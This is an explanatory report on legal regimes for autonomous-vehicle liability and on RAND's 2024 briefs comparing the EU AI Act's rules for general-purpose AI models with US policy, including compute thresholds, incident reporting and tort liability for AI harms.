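In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured AV causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The person in the driver's seat can claim too, because they were a passenger while the car drove itself. This addresses the American experts' main complaint about no-fault insurance, since the victim is paid quickly and an unsafe manufacturer may still have to pay.

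Australia had a harder problem because some of its injury insurance schemes cover only harm from the "driving of" a vehicle, or require proof that someone was at fault. Software is not a person and cannot be negligent, so someone hit by an AV might get nothing. The National Transport Commission offered six options, and a clear majority of respondents wanted to extend the existing schemes to crashes that software causes. But vehicle owners could then pay for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums. The commission suggested giving insurers a stronger right to recover money, or creating a pool of money from the companies responsible.

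The Canadian trade association wanted a single policy to cover both careless drivers and faulty technology. An injured person would only have to show that the vehicle caused the collision. In Japan, owners already had to buy insurance that compensated victims, and the government planned to apply the same insurance to AVs. A Japanese expert thought that at levels 4 and 5 the manufacturer should pay the premium.

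Stanley and colleagues recommended that American policymakers study these systems, but noted that all four countries have stronger social safety nets than the United States, including wider access to medical insurance. An injured American may have to sue to pay the hospital bill, so a rule borrowed from Britain would have to cover more in the United States than it does in Britain.

### Six countries compared

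In 2023, Stanley, Brian Eastman and others wrote an article for the *Journal of Law and Mobility* comparing AV law in Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the UK. It focuses on highly and fully automated vehicles, and RAND summarizes it in *A Comparative Look at Various Countries' Legal Regimes Governing Automated Vehicles*. According to her July 2023 TRB biography, Stanley was co-leading a RAND study of six countries and four US states. Her RAND staff page lists her as the leader of such a study in 2024. RAND does not appear to have published a report on it.

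Germany and France have different rules on who is responsible. German law makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for injuries it causes, whether a person or software was driving. The keeper's insurer pays and may then claim against the manufacturer. Since 2021, the keeper of a level 4 vehicle has also had to appoint a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* describes a project that already runs level 4 shuttles in public transport near Darmstadt.

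In France, the insurer of a vehicle involved in a crash must compensate an injured pedestrian in almost every case. Under the country's 2021 reform of criminal responsibility, the person in the car is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives while the automated system is working as intended. The manufacturer can be prosecuted if its fault leads to a death or injury. Injured pedestrians in France and Germany would therefore both be paid without proving that a driver was careless, but the two countries put different people under pressure to prevent the crash.

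### British and American law in 2026

Britain kept its rule that the insurer pays first and added the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorize it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offenses while the car is driving itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid request to do so. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

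The Act also requires AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than the average-driver test in RAND's 2014 guide. The government planned to allow pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States has done less. Through 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AV safety or liability, and House members took up another bill in early 2026. State tort law still decides most claims, much as the experts in the 2020 study expected. The rules change so quickly that they are hard to track. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a survey for the transportation department in Washington, D.C. (DDOT), appeared in April 2026, but much of the work dates from the second half of 2024.

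Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and carmakers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible, and the driver two-thirds, for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot software. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including punitive damages. Autopilot is only a level 2 system, and a level 4 car may have no driver to share the blame.

The same problem arises with traffic tickets. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police give the manufacturer a notice when an AV breaks a traffic rule with nobody at the wheel. Insurers and the courts still decide who compensates an injured person.

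## What did the briefs for Congress say about regulating AI?

In 2024 Stanley led a RAND project that explained the EU AI Act, a new law regulating AI systems according to their risk, to congressional staff. She and her coauthors thought large American companies would probably follow the Act whatever Congress did. They suggested that the US government could work with the EU on safety tests, collect the same reports and track serious incidents. President Trump has since revoked the executive order they compared with the Act, and the main American laws on the most capable models now come from states.

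### The papers and their authors

RAND launched the series in August 2024 with researchers on both sides of the Atlantic, according to insideHPC's *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024). RAND's *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024) describes the method as a rapid review of recent literature. The team chose subjects that Congress was already discussing and that the EU AI Act also covered to some extent. Each paper offers options rather than firm recommendations. The papers summarize research for busy people and contain no new evidence such as the interviews in Stanley's 2020 insurance study.

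The series includes at least four papers:

- one on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks (August 8, 2024)
- one on AI and privacy law (August 8, 2024)
- a primer on the EU AI Act (November 20, 2024)
- one on liability for harm from AI systems (2024)

Stanley is the second of five authors on the GPAI and liability papers, alongside Gregory Smith, Krystyna Marcinek, Paul Cormarie and Salil Gunashekar. The evidence that she contributed to the privacy paper and the primer is that RAND credits her with leading the project.

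The primer covers the whole Act. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules when most regulators relied on ethics guidelines and recommendations. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The main requirement for chatbots is that they be identified as machines, and almost no requirements apply to spam filters.

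The privacy paper covered a subject Stanley had worked on since her years as a communications lawyer. In a description that appears in beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Privacy Law*, RAND presents the paper as a short snapshot meant to start a discussion. When it came out, the United States had no federal equivalent to the EU's general data protection law. The country instead had a patchwork of narrow rules, which Stanley and Wagner had described in their 2015 study of car data.

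### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

Classifying AI by use works badly for a model that can write code, summarize medical records and help with homework. EU lawmakers argued about such models until the end of the negotiations. According to Aspen Digital, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all of them, while the Council, which represents national governments, preferred a voluntary code because it feared holding back young European firms. The European Commission proposed stricter obligations for the most capable models, and the final law adopted this tiered approach.

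Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, explained the result. The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model, even if it is based outside the EU. What matters is whether the company makes the model available there, directly or through another firm. Every GPAI provider has four duties:

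- keep technical documentation for regulators, including how it trained and tested the model
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to meet their own duties
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a detailed summary of the content it used for training

The second duty applies if, for example, an American lab supplies a model to a small firm in Lyon, which turns it into a tool for screening job applicants. The firm has to meet strict rules because this is a high-risk use, but it did not train the model and can't describe the model's data or limits without the lab's help. The EU's AI Office can ask the lab for more information than the firm can, including details of the model's design and its estimated energy use. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (the numbers set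 during training) and information about its architecture and use.

The Act adds four more duties for models with systemic risk, its label for the wide-reaching risks of the most capable models. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
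- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

A serious incident could be a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Open-source models are not exempt at this level.

A provider that breaks the GPAI rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is 300 million euros. For a company with a turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum is 15 million euros, which could ruin a start-up.

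Smith and colleagues stressed that much was still undecided in August 2024. The Act did not specify which tests a company had to run or what counted as adequate cybersecurity. It left much of this to a code of practice that the AI Office would draw up with companies and others by May 2025. Smith and colleagues saw this as an opportunity for American companies, since many of the few firms with models that capable were in the United States.

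### One model under two thresholds

The EU has two ways to decide that a model carries systemic risk. The first is based on the number of calculations used to train it. The threshold is 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), which the Commission can change as technology develops. The second is for the Commission to designate a model below the threshold because it judges the model's capabilities to be high enough. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

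The United States had a similar rule at the time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their development plans, their cybersecurity and the results of any adversarial tests. For most models the threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's.

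A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls between the two thresholds, at five times the EU's and half the American one.

| Training compute | Duties under the EU AI Act | Duties under the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | The four general duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | The four general duties and the four for systemic risk | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | The same eight duties | Report plans, security and test results |

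The two sets of rules differed even for the largest model in the table. The EU required the developer to test the model, while the executive order required it only to report the results of any tests it had chosen to run.

Smith and colleagues noted that computing power is only one rough measure of risk. If a company finds a training method that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computing, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 FLOP takes 2 × 10^25. The model is just as capable, but it falls below the American threshold while staying above the European one.

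### The three options

The first option was to cooperate on testing standards. The EU required state-of-the-art evaluations without specifying which ones qualified, and the executive order had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write testing guidelines. NIST and the AI Office could develop standards together, along with Britain's AI Safety Institute and perhaps Singapore and Japan. A company could then run one set of tests for several markets.

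This is sensible, but it depends on having good tests to agree on. RAND's later *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* still calls the science of evaluating these models "nascent and evolving". Governments that agree too early could all rely on the same weak test.

The second option was for Congress to require American companies to send the US government whatever they send to the EU under the GPAI rules. If the developer of the 5 × 10^25 model tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the EU could see the results, but the executive order would not have required the company to send them to the US government. Matching the EU's rules would require this with little extra work for the company, which would already have written the report. Congress could also give American firms that build on a model the same technical information that European firms get.

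A copying rule covers only what the EU asks for, so if a company uses a model internally or sells it only in the United States, there may be no European report to copy. Smith and colleagues thought it unlikely that large multinationals would stay out of the EU market permanently, but they suggested that the United States could keep its own reporting rule for models above 10^26 FLOP.

The third option was to track how companies manage risks and what goes wrong. Companies could report serious incidents and describe their precautions, perhaps only for the gravest dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The brief also said the government might require strong cybersecurity for the most powerful models to keep dangerous people from stealing them.

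### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The GPAI rules are meant to prevent harm, and they do not compensate anyone. *Liability for harms from AI systems* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) examines how US tort law applies to such harm and, like the other papers in the series, offers options for American policymakers. RAND also published a separate, longer report that year, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote it without Stanley, according to a law blog's notice, *AI Liability* (2024).

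American tort law already applies to AI companies without a new statute. An analysis in Lawfare explains that judges make most of this law case by case and that it covers risky activities by default. Applying it is difficult. Suppose a clinic buys an assistant that answers patients' messages, which a software company built on a large lab's model. The assistant tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday, and he has a heart attack on Sunday.

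He could sue the clinic for relying on the assistant, the software company for building it badly, or the lab for supplying a model that gives dangerous advice. Each can blame the other two, whereas the pedestrian hit by an autonomous vehicle at least knows which company built the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists divided responsibility as one reason existing liability law may not suit general-purpose AI. Another is that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep much of their risk management private.

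The EU had tried to make such cases easier. In September 2022 the Commission made two proposals, which Hacker (2022) criticized as half-hearted in *The European AI Liability Directives*. The first, a new AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence, according to Axios' *Next up for AI in the EU* (2023). If the patient showed that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the bad advice. The second proposal updated the EU's product liability rules to cover software, so that the patient could claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless.

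Only the second proposal became law, and member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that the withdrawal leaves small businesses and ordinary people with most of the risk. But the directive might not have helped much. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor, thought that making claims easier to prove was not enough for language models that behave unpredictably, and he favored moving toward strict liability. A study for the European Parliament also called for strict liability for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

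The United States has left the question mostly to the courts. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, predicted that courts, agencies and legislatures would resolve it over time. The ALI project that James Anderson joined aims to give judges principles drawn from existing tort law. Its members include Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld. In 2020, Stanley and her coauthors discussed Geistfeld's proposal for presale safety tests.

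Lawsuits are one of the main ways to get compensation in the near term because federal legislation has moved slowly, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to test before release. That prospect may do less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 American experts on such dangers in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), starting from the view that nobody yet knew how well the various legal measures would work.

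### What changed after 2024

Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, less than six months after the GPAI paper came out, which left the American half of the paper's comparison out of date. As of June 2025, Congress had still passed no law giving an agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A later order, EO 14409, set up a classified government assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities and lets agencies choose "trusted partners" who get early access to frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* describes the approach as voluntary. EO 14409 is narrower than the 2023 order, which also covered dangers such as biological weapons and required companies to report.

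States have adopted rules close to the third option. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has gone further than the RAND options and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). However, the reports go to state officials, while the RAND researchers wanted them to go to the federal government.

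The compute thresholds may become outdated, especially the American one. The European Commission acknowledged, as Smith and colleagues noted, that later models might reach the same capabilities with less computing. Some of the most capable models could then fall below the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the order would not have covered them. California's law uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so it could have the same problem.

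The EU's lower threshold works better, and the Commission can still designate a capable model that falls below it. But 10^25 FLOP gets cheaper every year, so the threshold will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. Both problems support the RAND authors' caution about using computing power to measure risk, and both are reasons to test capabilities directly.

The EU has also amended its own law. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The firm in Lyon therefore has more time to prepare its hiring tool. The duties for GPAI models had already begun to apply in August 2025. The code of practice came out in July 2025, about two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, which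 mostly fits the RAND authors' expectation that American companies would take part.

### Should the United States follow the EU?

The RAND authors gave two main reasons for adopting some or all of the EU's GPAI rules: companies would face similar rules in both markets, and American consumers would get the same protection as Europeans. The extra cost may be small for a company that already complies in Europe. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) found that the EU's risk-based thinking was spreading abroad, though unevenly.

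The technology industry objects that the EU's rules are badly designed. In *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, publicized a legal study by Martin Ebers that predicted legal uncertainty, overregulation and unjustified costs. CCIA's members would pay those costs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Ebers also made a serious argument in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the category of general-purpose AI (GPAI) is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The same model can write birthday poems or advise heart patients, and the dangers of those uses are very different.

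That argument works for the clinic's assistant, where the risk depends largely on how people use it. It works less well for a model that can find security holes or help make a weapon. Such a model is dangerous wherever someone gets hold of it, and its developer is much better able to test for this than a firm that rents access.

Smith and colleagues were cautious because nobody yet knew how the EU would fill in the details. Their caution has proved sound, since if Congress had copied the whole Act in 2024, it would have copied deadlines that the EU later moved. Some Americans also feared that regulation would slow innovation, though the Congressional Research Service reports that other analysts see the choice between regulation and innovation as a false one and prefer a mix of targeted rules.

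Copying the EU's reporting and incident rules would avoid most of these problems. Congress would not have to accept the EU's list of high-risk uses or its timetable, and the government would learn about dangerous failures sooner. Congress could also easily undo the rules if the reports turned out to be useless.
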